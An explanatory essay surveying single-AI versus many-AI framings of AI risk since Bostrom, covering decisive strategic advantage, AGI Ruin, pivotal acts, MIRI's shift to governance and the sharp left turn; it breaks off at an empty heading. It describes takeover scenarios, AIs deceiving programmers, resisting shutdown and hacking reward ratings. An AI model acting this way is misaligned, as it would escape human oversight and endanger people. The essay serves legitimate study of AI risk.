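# One decisive AI or many: singleton assumptions in alignment writing since 2020

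## What a singleton is, and what changed in alignment writing before 2020

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. A system is misaligned when it pursues something else, either because its makers specified the wrong goal or because training produced a goal that nobody chose. In much of the field's early writing, researchers asked what would happen if a misaligned system became a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds humans at nearly every kind of intellectual work. They mostly pictured only one such machine, whose goals would determine the whole future. From about 2016, some researchers began writing instead about many AI systems, companies and governments interacting. Others still focused on one system after 2020, or described a race that narrows to one or two projects.

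These writers are easy to misread, because "one AI decides everything" can be a forecast, a simplification or one scenario out of several.

### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and would have effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

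Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers more than AI. His first examples are a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine also counts if nobody else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Some much looser arrangements count too. If all advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count the cultures and their shared values together as one agency. A moral code that requires followers to favour other followers might also qualify. Once enough people follow it and can check on each other, holdouts gain by joining, and the code could end up coordinating the whole world without a ruler.

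A singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that every participant would rather avoid. Its citizens can still have conflicting aims and elect their leaders. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

Bostrom also proposed a singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and thought it more likely true than not. His case rested at least as much on history as on AI. Hunter-gatherer bands gave way to chiefdoms, then to city-states, nation states and international bodies, and if the trend continues it ends in a singleton. He listed AI, surveillance and lie detection among the technologies that might help bring one about, and cryptography as one that might hinder it. A reader can therefore accept the hypothesis and still reject every scenario in which an AI seizes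 the world. Alignment writers tended to give AI more prominence. LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the field's discussion, has a glossary entry titled *Singleton* whose first example is an AI that has gone through an "intelligence explosion", followed by a world government with mind-control technology.

A decisive strategic advantage is one route to a singleton. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined it as a lead in technology and other capacities large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The holder could be an AI, a company or a state. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* applies the definition to a superpower that gets the right AI technology first. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000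 might not be enough today.

An actor can have a decisive advantage without using it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been in a position to get one. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The US government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which it would have given up its monopoly and an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the plan, and no singleton formed.

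Bostrom thought an AI in the same position would be less likely to hold back. People and governments get diminishing returns from most resources, so they rarely risk everything to gain more, but an AI's goals might not have diminishing returns. Human conspirators also have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, then thirty-five of those sixty can do the same to the other twenty-five. A single unified agent does not face this risk. And with a large enough technological lead, an AI might be able to conquer with very little loss. The first two reasons assume that the AI is one agent with open-ended aims, which depends on how people build it and does not follow from its being very capable.

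### How one project could pull away

Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to strong superintelligence, a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Whether a single project wins depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start, the time between one developer reaching a given capability and the next developer reaching it. Bostrom looked at six technology races of the Cold War, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, and put the gap between the leader and its nearest follower at between one and 60 months. With gaps like these, a takeoff of a few days would be over before the runner-up's began, while a takeoff lasting decades would have several projects going through it at the same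 time.

The main reason to expect speed is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. Bostrom writes the growth of a system's intelligence, *I*, as a ratio:

*dI/dt = O / R*

Here *O* is optimisation power, the skilled design effort that goes into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. At first people supply nearly all of *O*. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system starts to supply more of *O* than the project developing it and the rest of the world combined. If *R* then stays constant and the system devotes all its intelligence, *I*, to improving itself, *O* rises in proportion to *I*, and *I* grows exponentially.

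If *R* falls as *I* grows, progress is faster still. In Bostrom's illustration, a system has been doubling in capacity every 18 months. After the crossover, its next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months it has grown a thousandfold. But if *R* rises in proportion to *I*, growth is linear and there is no intelligence explosion. Bostrom gave reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level, but conceded that the shape of the curve there was not well understood.

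The loop could make a modest lead decisive even in a moderate takeoff. Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff in which a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months before its nearest rival, it finishes in month 12, while the rival reaches the crossover in month 15 and would finish in month 18. Bostrom expects the leader to win even though the two takeoffs overlap. His conclusion also depends on a superintelligence being able to disable its rivals in the time it has left, which he discusses in the next chapter.

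### Three claims that often travel together

In Bostrom's scenario, one AI system is decisive, the project that built it is decisive, and the world ends up under one authority. Each of these three predictions can come true without the other two.

A single AI system can decide the world's future even if no project is ahead of the others and nobody rules afterwards. If a dozen AI companies were equally advanced, one of their systems, no better than the rest, could release a pathogen that destroys civilisation, along with the data centres that run the system. It would not need a decisive strategic advantage to do this, because destroying the world is easier than dominating it. A safety plan that covered only the leading project would miss this case.

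The American nuclear monopoly is an example of a decisive project, if Bostrom's tentative reading is right. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and put the United States ahead of all other countries for four years. No machine made the decisions, and the world kept its many governments. An AI company could reach a similar position through thousands of narrow tools, each of little importance by itself, and then choose not to conquer anyone.

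A world republic that nations form by treaty over several decades would be a single authority without a decisive system or project. Bostrom thought a catastrophe might hasten such a development, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. The republic could govern a hundred competing AI developers, none of them dominant.

The phrase "one system" is ambiguous. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, pointed out that the running copies of an AI could together outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different parties might control different copies. She imagined a company that sells versions of its AI to many organisations, each modified for the buyer's goals. That AI has in some sense taken over the world, but the agents doing the work are acting for much of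 society. So we cannot tell how many agents there are by counting models, since copies of one model could serve thousands of parties with conflicting goals or all work towards the same end.

### What researchers study and what they expect

A researcher can study one model at a time without believing that a single AI will run the world. A team that tests whether a chatbot deceives its users has chosen that chatbot as its unit of analysis, the thing the research examines. Questions such as whether a model follows instructions, or lets people switch it off, matter whether the world has one powerful system or a million.

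It also works the other way round: someone can study several systems and conclude that one will rule. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein did something close to this in a draft on what they call the polarity problem. They ask how likely a unipolar outcome is, in which one agent holds decisive power, compared with a multipolar outcome, in which several agents hold comparable power. Their basic model has two AIs. The one that arrives first attacks as soon as it can, and the latecomer prepares a defence as soon as it can. The attacker wins if

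*attack time < lag time + defence time*

where lag time is how long after the first AI the second one begins its takeoff. Suppose that the second AI starts ten days late and needs five days to prepare a defence. An attack that takes twelve days succeeds, and one that takes twenty fails. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work through an example in which somebody expects a lag of months, with attack and defence each taking days. The model then gives a probability of at least 0.92 for a unipolar outcome. The number shows how to use the model and is not their forecast. Still, this is research about interacting systems that can come out strongly in favour of one winner.

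### Stipulated, argued or conditional

When a text assumes one powerful AI, then, it matters how the author uses that premise. An author can stipulate it for simplicity without claiming that it is true, argue for it, or treat it as conditional, one case among several.

Each kind of premise calls for a different criticism. Objecting that a stipulated premise is unrealistic does little good unless the conclusion depends on it. An argued premise should be judged by the reasons given for it. For a conditional premise, the main questions are how probable the condition is and whether other people keep the "if" when they repeat the conclusion.

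Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are unusually open about their assumptions. They define the polarity problem as the probability of a unipolar outcome given that at least one strategic, power-seeking artificial general intelligence exists. They list eight simplifying assumptions, including that there are only two AIs, that the AIs act once, and that they cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. They relax four of the eight later in the draft.

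In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the length of takeoff has no effect on whether one AI wins, whereas Bostrom made it a key variable. This difference comes from the model's set-up rather than from a disagreement about the world. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that takeoff lasts equally long for both AIs, so its length cancels out of the comparison. They also assume that an attack on an undefended rival always succeeds, however small the attacker's edge. For Bostrom, the outcome depends mostly on the size of that edge, which a slow takeoff keeps small.

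*Superintelligence* is less committed to a single winner than its reputation suggests. Bostrom's argument for one depends on the speed of takeoff. He expects the leading project to be almost certainly alone in a fast takeoff, thinks a moderate one could go either way, and expects that in a slow one several projects would probably go through the transition in parallel. A later chapter covers multipolar scenarios, including competing superintelligences, human wages below subsistence, and the possibility that such a world later merges into a singleton anyway. The book favours one winner because Bostrom also argues that a slow takeoff is improbable. A reader who rejects that argument can accept the rest of the analysis and expect many powers.

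### The move towards many systems

An account of AI risk has a singleton-style framing if the outcome it describes depends on one system, or on one project that has got ahead of the rest. It has a many-system framing if the outcome depends on interactions among several AI systems, developers or institutions.

Doubts about a single winner appeared soon after Bostrom's book. In a guest passage in Grace's notes of October 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. In 2016 the economist Robin Hanson published *The Age of Em*, which describes a society of competing emulated minds.

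Most of the many-system framing then came from four works. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed that superintelligent abilities could arrive as a large collection of AI services for particular tasks, with no single agent in charge. Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) described people gradually losing control of an economy full of AI systems that pursue measurable targets, some of which come to seek influence. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), usually called ARCHES, set out research directions for a world in which many groups of people delegate to many AI systems. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, proposed research on how AI agents could cooperate with each other and with people.

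Drexler and Christiano offered a different forecast, whereas the two works of 2020 mainly proposed a different unit of analysis. Somebody could take up either programme and still expect one system to win in the end. Daniel Kokotajlo responded to the forecasts in August 2019 with a post titled "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", which the reading list in *Decisive strategic advantage* includes alongside Christiano's post of that March.

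## MIRI's 2022 argument that the first dangerous system decides the outcome

Not everyone accepted the turn towards many systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that had worked on alignment since the 2000s. His *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) gives a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least the breadth of human ability, will kill everyone. He described the list as poorly organised, and its items overlap, but items 2 to 7 and item 9 form one argument about strategy. Most of the others concern the technical difficulty of alignment.

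Yudkowsky takes for granted orthogonality, the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give a system reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. His standard for success is low, since he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks alignment is possible, and writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he expects them to have to do it without the textbook, in a hurry, and without making a single fatal mistake.

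The strategic argument goes roughly like this:

1. A sufficiently capable AI can overpower humanity, starting from little more than an internet connection (item 2).
2. If a misaligned AI runs at that level, everyone dies, so alignment has to work on the first critical try (item 3).
3. Other developers reach the same level soon after the leader, and the leader cannot prevent this by holding back or by building something weaker (items 4 and 5).
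4. Whoever gets there first must therefore use AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. This is a pivotal act (item 6).
5. No AI weak enough to be harmless could carry out such an act (items 7 and 9).

If all five are true, somebody has to run an AI that could kill everyone, give it an enormous task, and get it right the first time.

### Overpowering humanity

Yudkowsky begins with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He sees no reason for an AGI to stop at the human level. In his usual example of what it could then do, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades somebody who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a nanoscale factory, which builds microscopic machines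 that run on sunlight and copy themselves from elements in the air. They spread through the atmosphere, get into people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment.

Critics used to reply that even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how proteins fold. Yudkowsky notes that he hears this less often since AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2 helps with one step, but building a self-copying factory would take much more, and for the rest he relies on theoretical work about what nanotechnology could physically do. He offers the scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so rejecting nanotechnology isn't enough to refute him. An AI could also hack enough computers to build a smarter successor, or manipulate the people it talks to.

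A weaker point in Yudkowsky's argument is that it pits a very powerful AI against people more or less as they are now. Paul Christiano, who had doubted since 2014 that there would be a single winner, objected to this in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", also published in June 2022. He agreed that AI systems could well take control from humanity deliberately and permanently, but he thought it very unlikely that one failure would set off a sudden disaster. He expected that before any AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, slightly weaker AIs would have either killed people in more boring ways or transformed human research. He also did not expect an AI to get that far while hiding its abilities, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things.

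Christiano thinks an AI that could have conquered the world of 2022 will arrive in a world with much better defences. This is a strong objection to the premise that one system suddenly becomes decisive, but it is much less reassuring about survival, since one of his two possibilities is that weaker AIs have already killed us. Yudkowsky's list contains two replies. He expects fast gains in capability (item 15), which would leave little time for the intermediate systems to matter, and he expects several superintelligences to cooperate and leave humans out (items 34 and 35).

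### The first critical try

A critical try is any operation of an AI capable enough that misalignment would kill everyone. The first one need not involve the first AGI, and a developer might not notice that it has started. Whether an operation qualifies depends on what the AI can do, with or without permission. Yudkowsky's examples are an AI that its makers have authorised to build nanotechnology, an unauthorised AI that can get onto the internet and pay somebody to mix the ingredients, and an AI that can improve itself until it is able to do the same.

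Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having only one attempt. Scientists usually solve hard problems by learning from many failed attempts. He expects that if people could go back four years whenever an AGI destroyed the world, they would work out within a hundred years which ideas were sound.

Christiano accepted that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he complained that Yudkowsky often conflated this with a different claim, that nobody can learn much about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal that way. He thought the lack of a second chance made the problem much harder for institutions, because nothing forces a company to solve it before going ahead, but affected the science less.

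Yudkowsky grants in item 3 that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker AIs that will not kill them if something goes wrong, but he doubts how much of it will still apply to more capable ones. He argues in item 13 that some problems will not show up in weak systems, and his example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. If this kind of deception is about midway in the order in which a superintelligence's alignment problems appear as AIs get more capable, then about half of those problems would first appear after AIs had started to deceive the people studying them. Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to guess what those problems are, and their solutions would have to keep working in a far more capable system.

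Yudkowsky says he is guessing when he places deception in the middle. His disagreement with Christiano is therefore about how closely a safe AI resembles a dangerous one. Accepting the phrase "first critical try" doesn't settle that question, since a reader can accept it and still expect the try to go well.

### Five more developers within two years

In item 4 of the list, Yudkowsky predicts that two years after the leading developer has the capability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. People sometimes misread the list as a forecast that one laboratory will build AGI while everybody else is nowhere near. GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Over time, this lets weaker groups with a smaller share of the world's computing power do what only the leader could do before.

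Yudkowsky gives no consistent figure for the leader's head start, but competitors are close behind in every version. In several items on his list, Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he accuses of openly disdaining talk of AGI safety, destroys the world six months later. In another item, it does so two years later. If somebody stopped Facebook, an open-source group might do it a year later.

The competitors matter because every one of them faces a critical try of its own. Take six developers, the leader and the five others, and suppose for illustration that each has a 90 per cent chance of getting alignment right, independently of the rest. The chance that all six succeed is

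*0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53*

If each of twenty developers has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is about 12 per cent. These numbers are not Yudkowsky's, and he would think 90 per cent wildly optimistic. The calculation also assumes that the leader's success does not help the others. If the leader could share a method that worked, later developers who used it would have much better odds. Yudkowsky's remarks about Facebook suggest that he did not expect all of them to use it.

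This is also why Yudkowsky thinks restraint by the leader achieves little. He compares building only a weak, safe AI to building a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop Facebook from destroying the world. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would gain some time, because weaker developers would take longer to get there. He says the time limit would go away only if hardware and software progress both halted completely across the whole Earth, which he did not treat as a realistic option in 2022.

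The argument so far involves many actors. It becomes singleton-style because Yudkowsky thinks one event will settle the outcome before rivals can affect it. In his view, a misaligned AI built by the leading developer would kill everyone before a second developer caught up, and a leader with an aligned AI would have to act before then. He argues for this premise rather than stipulating it. The result also depends more on a fast attack than on a long lead. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a second AI that starts two years late loses to any attack that takes less than two years, and Yudkowsky imagines a war that ends in a second.

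An Effective Altruism Forum reader, commenting on Andrew Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), questioned whether later developers would be so dangerous once one project had succeeded. If the first AGI is safe, it might protect people while other projects continue. It could help deploy vaccines against engineered viruses, threaten to shut down any AI that attacks, and help parties strike bargains. It might also use its commercial advantage to extend its lead. The reader asked why anyone should assume that attack is so much easier than defence, but admitted that careful work takes time, so a project that builds AGI first by being good at AI might then fall behind less cautious ones.

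### What a pivotal act would have to do

Yudkowsky's term "pivotal" originally covered disasters as well as successes, according to *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains alignment concepts. By late 2021 researchers used it only for good events that decisively settle a win or make one much more likely. The forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes the definition "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Its author first heard people discuss the term in 2020, and thought it spread after MIRI published a series of conversations about alignment in 2021. Arbital argues for keeping the definition strict because someone who has lost an argument about whether a plan is important enough may be tempted to broaden the term to include the plan.

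Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", by having an AI build microscopic machines that find and destroy them. He says he does not advocate this, because the machines would have to operate all over the world, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. He offers the example as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would need. Every pivotal act he knows of is outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose in public without seeming extreme, so he chose one he could disown.

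In item 7 he claims that there are no weak pivotal acts, meaning pivotal acts that an AI could perform while being too weak to hurt anyone. He argues that the people who want to go on building AGI are about as capable as the people who want to stop them, and will resist. If stopping them were easy, someone could already do it without AI. If it is hard, the AI has to do things that its makers cannot work out for themselves, and an AI that can do those things is dangerous. Using GPT-4 to improve public debate on Twitter might be nice, he writes, but Facebook would keep building AGI anyway. In item 9 he compares an AI performing a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its design keeps it stable. He adds in item 30 that if people could not have devised the AI's plan, they cannot check it before the AI carries it out.

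This is a plausibility argument together with a report that people have looked for weak pivotal acts and found none. It relies heavily on the idea of a single act. Christiano thought this idea was misguided, because many smaller contributions could add up without any one of them being pivotal. Aligned AIs could speed up alignment research, give convincing demonstrations of the danger, and use up what he called "free energy", the easy opportunities that a misaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

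Christiano also pointed out that a company able to carry out a pivotal act, such as destroying every GPU in the world against the wishes of every government, could dictate other terms as well, and that governments would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. In Bostrom's terms, the company would have a decisive strategic advantage. In Yudkowsky's plan, the company uses this advantage for one limited purpose, which would not by itself make it a singleton. But the ban on AGI has to last, and someone has to be able to enforce it, so the world after a pivotal act would resemble a singleton at least in this respect.

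### Critch's objection

Critch attacked the idea of a pivotal act in April 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin* came out. He had heard dozens of people in the communities around AI safety argue for one, sometimes as a joke but in at least a dozen cases seriously. As he reconstructs it, the argument starts from the premise that AGI could cause human extinction. If the first group to build AGI does so safely but lets other projects continue, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe one, so the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

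Critch agrees with nearly everything before the "so", except that he would say *the world* lets the other projects continue. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first. It can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. The company therefore does not have to do everything itself, by force, at the last minute.

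Much of his case concerns the years before anyone could carry out the act. A company that plans to sabotage its competitors has to hire people who are comfortable with that. They will struggle to work with other institutions and, as the company grows, to trust each other. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them. Other companies will hear about the plan from people who change jobs, and because they fear an attack, they will race harder and take more risks. So the intention does harm even if nobody acts on it, and it intensifies the race towards a single winner.

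Critch still wanted humanity to have ways of shutting down dangerous hardware in an emergency, such as devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But he objected to AGI companies planning to build and use them. As far as he could tell, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had no such plans.

His second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, came out in June and responds to Yudkowsky directly. Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that there are no weak pivotal acts, and takes it as a reason why no single actor should attempt one. He proposes a pivotal process instead, in which many institutions each contribute part of the change. In his example, the internet becomes far more secure and gains a kind of immune system, a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world,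 but a process if several states and companies designed, built and installed different parts of it. The process could happen piece by piece. Critch thinks it would be safer and more practical to try this, though he does not predict that humanity will manage it.

### The replies

Yudkowsky answered in the comments under Critch's post. He asked about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters and monitor every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Another commenter suspected that the immune system would not work. They argued that a program that can recognise rogue AI has to be complicated, so a superhuman hacker could probably get into it and suppress the alarm until the AI was out of reach.

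A longer reply, apparently by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, offered a gentler pivotal act. A group could use AGI to create detailed emulations of human brains, then run thousands of very fast copies of its best thinkers. They could monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene where necessary, without destroying property on a huge scale. The author did not object to processes and would choose one if it were the most likely to succeed. He objected to Critch's wish to make pivotal acts shameful to discuss, because that would leave humanity unprepared if it needed one.

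The same reply distinguishes two meanings of "safer": causing less harm directly and reducing harm overall. When the US Food and Drug Administration held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm that bad tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a cautious AGI project that waits for many institutions to agree is less likely to destroy the world itself, but waiting could still be fatal if a careless project is a year behind. The author expected an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, unless somebody completed a pivotal act or process first.

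Another commenter in the thread put the chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act would be the solution at only 2 to 5 per cent. They thought the concept discourages people from considering many small changes that could together shift the situation, such as a steady increase in the number of developers who take safety seriously.

A reader commenting on Critch's April post had already explained much of this disagreement. The reader said that people who favour pivotal acts picture a world in which they are worried and most institutions are not, so telling them that this is a job for the United Nations does not help if they have no way of making the United Nations care. That seems right. Critch and Yudkowsky agree about the danger and that no weak AI could remove it. They disagree about whether governments and companies can cooperate in time, and neither gives much evidence on that question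 in these exchanges.

### From alignment research to an international halt

MIRI later turned to governments. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* in January 2024. MIRI still expected human extinction from a loss of control to smarter-than-human AI. But since the release of ChatGPT, many more people, including policymakers, had begun to discuss this risk, and to discuss it better, which gave MIRI "a glimmer of hope". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explains that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful, relatively speaking, about agreements between governments to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. MIRI therefore made communication and policy its new priority.

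MIRI's aim soon became more specific. In May, Gretta Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In December, MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research together. A member of its communications team, answering a forum question, said that MIRI now had a new technical governance team and did some work in Washington and much less alignment research than before.

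The technical governance team then worked on what a halt would involve. In its 2025 research agenda, "AI Governance to Avoid Extinction", the team favours building an "off switch" (the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI internationally) and later using it. The team also considers a national project in which the United States races ahead and takes control of AI development everywhere, but judges the risk unacceptable. In November 2025, members of the team proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance.

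MIRI dropped the decisive project from its plan for survival. In *AGI Ruin* the leading developer had to save everyone with its own AI, whereas in the later proposals many governments act before anybody has an AI strong enough for a pivotal act. This is close to what Critch had called a pivotal process, and it is the exception that Yudkowsky had allowed in item 4, a halt to progress across the whole Earth. MIRI could therefore change its strategy without giving up the 2022 argument. It only had to become more optimistic about politics or more pessimistic about other approaches, and the newsletter reports some of both.

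MIRI kept more of the single-system picture in its account of the danger. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, centred their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on one misaligned superintelligence. The governance team's agenda also covers misuse, war between great powers and lasting authoritarian rule, none of which requires a single AI to escape control. Someone who expects many AIs to push humanity aside gradually could support the same treaty, so advocating a halt does not require believing that one system will decide the outcome.

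That picture does affect how strict the treaty has to be. If one misaligned system can kill everyone, an agreement that covers nine developers out of ten may only postpone the disaster until the tenth catches up. The signatories would have to watch computing facilities in countries that never signed and be prepared to shut them down. The question Yudkowsky put to Critch in 2022, about who does the monitoring and what happens to a country that refuses, therefore applies to MIRI's proposals too.

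## The sharp left turn: capabilities that outrun alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI that has behaved well for years could still prove unsafe just when it matters most, and in 2022 Soares called that moment the "sharp left turn". *Sharp Left Turn*, a glossary entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, describes a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalise across many domains as it trains, but the alignment properties that held at earlier stages do not. To generalise here means to keep working in situations unlike those in training.

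If AI develops this way, much of what developers learnt from earlier models will stop applying just as the first critical try begins. That would be bad whether there were one developer or ten. Whether a single AI then decides the future is a different question, although Soares does not separate the two.

### Why reality corrects beliefs but not goals

Much of the argument is already in *AGI Ruin*. In item 22, Yudkowsky claims that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, which works in any orderly environment. He uses this to explain how brains that evolved long before rockets could get people to the Moon. He sees no similarly simple core of alignment for training to find.

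Item 21 gives a reason for the difference. When an AI has a false belief, "reality hits back" because the AI makes wrong predictions, and training adjusts it to reduce the error. Training does not correct a wrong goal in this way as long as the AI behaves well in every situation its trainers test.

A company might train an AI to serve customers and reward it for high satisfaction ratings. One version of the AI might want satisfied customers, and another might want high ratings. As long as good service is the only way to get high ratings, the two versions act identically, and training doesn't favour either. They start to act differently once the AI learns how to hack the rating system. By contrast, a version that is wrong about prices will make mistakes from the first day, and training will correct it.

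In item 15, Yudkowsky expects fast gains in capability that break many of the assumptions behind an AI's alignment at about the same time. His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, directly or through relatives. He says people had not yet broken with that criterion when farming began, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff. They broke with it later, when contraception and much other technology arrived in a single burst that was very fast by the standards of evolution.

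In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares compares apes with humans. Apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They can't reason about genetic fitness, so it makes no difference that they don't care about it. Humans can reason about it, but that ability did not lead them to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms.

He then imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations to pursue objectives its staff describe in English. OpenMind also trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. All of this works, and OpenMind decides that alignment was easy. Then one system begins to do well far outside its training. It still avoids wishful thinking, as it was trained to, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere.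 But its training to accept shutdown does not carry over, because an AI can achieve almost any goal better if it stays on. It starts to resist shutdown and deceives its operators where that helps.

Soares compares capability to a well that many different kinds of training slide into. He calls the AI's goal a "free parameter", meaning that a highly capable system could be pursuing almost anything. Becoming that capable can also undo alignment that seemed to be there before, because the AI can now see which of its trained habits get in its way. None of this requires recursive self-improvement, just as humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

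Soares was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the problem. He did not think it was unusually hard by the standards of science. He argued that a language model's good answers to moral questions are not much evidence either way. He expected AIs to improve on many measures of alignment before the turn and thought this would create a false sense of security.

This makes Soares's forecast difficult to test. He acknowledged this and named some things that could change his mind, such as a better technical understanding of intelligence, or AIs that pass certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn. But he could not say in advance which thresholds, and he admitted that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until it was too late. Good behaviour in current models doesn't refute his forecast, but little in those models supports it either, so he has to rely on the theory of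 a simple core and on one historical case.

A commenter on Soares's post questioned the theory with an analogy from physics. Before the industrial revolution, someone might have reasoned that because matter and energy are fundamentally the same, people who learnt to harness huge amounts of energy would soon create huge amounts of matter. The premise is true, but the conclusion is false because making even a little matter takes too much energy. Similarly, scientific ability and the determined pursuit of goals may share a deep structure, and AIs may still become superhuman scientists long before they start resisting shutdown. In that case, people could get a great deal of help from AI before the turn.

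### Taking the argument apart

Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, divided the argument into three claims:

1. An AI's capabilities generalise far, to many domains that nobody trained it for.
2. Alignment techniques that used to work fail during this transition.
3. People can't prevent the transition or align the AI while it happens.

They added two optional claims that would make the danger greater if true: that capabilities in different domains all generalise at the same time, and that they do so in a sudden jump.

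Most of the mechanisms proposed for a sharp left turn concern capabilities. Training normally improves a model by making many small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers inside it. An AI could start to learn faster in another way, much as human culture outpaced genetic change. It might write notes to itself, search for better ways to prompt itself, or reason about how to think. If it has a lasting memory, its knowledge could grow past a critical point, and alignment methods would appear to work until then.

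A jump could come from what Krakovna and colleagues call a capability overhang. An AI might improve steadily at many skills but be unable to use them well because it lacks one other skill. Suppose it knows a lot about computers and people but has not understood that it is itself a program in training. Once it understands this, it can use its other knowledge to plan around its own situation. This understanding might come from a new input rather than further training, in which case there would be no opportunity to apply alignment methods that adjust its parameters.

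They relied mainly on Yudkowsky's list for the claim that alignment techniques would fail, and left the mechanisms for later work. Besides the missing core of alignment, they cited item 23 of *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky says that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, conflicts with the pursuit of almost any goal. He compares training for it to taking a system that has learnt arithmetic and teaching it that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555.

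One response is to give the AI good goals before the turn and let it protect them, since an AI that wants to help people has a reason to keep wanting to. This could work if the AI can reflect on its goals before its other abilities grow rapidly. But keeping a goal unchanged isn't enough if the goal was slightly wrong from the start. The AI that wanted high ratings could keep that goal and still hack the rating system.

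People might fail to intervene because the change is too fast, because nobody is paying attention, or because they notice the problem but can't solve it in time. Krakovna and colleagues also cite Yudkowsky's claim that developers can't coordinate to avoid building AGI. Rival developers enter the argument only at this point, and they make things worse by reducing the time available.

### One system a year ahead, or five within a month

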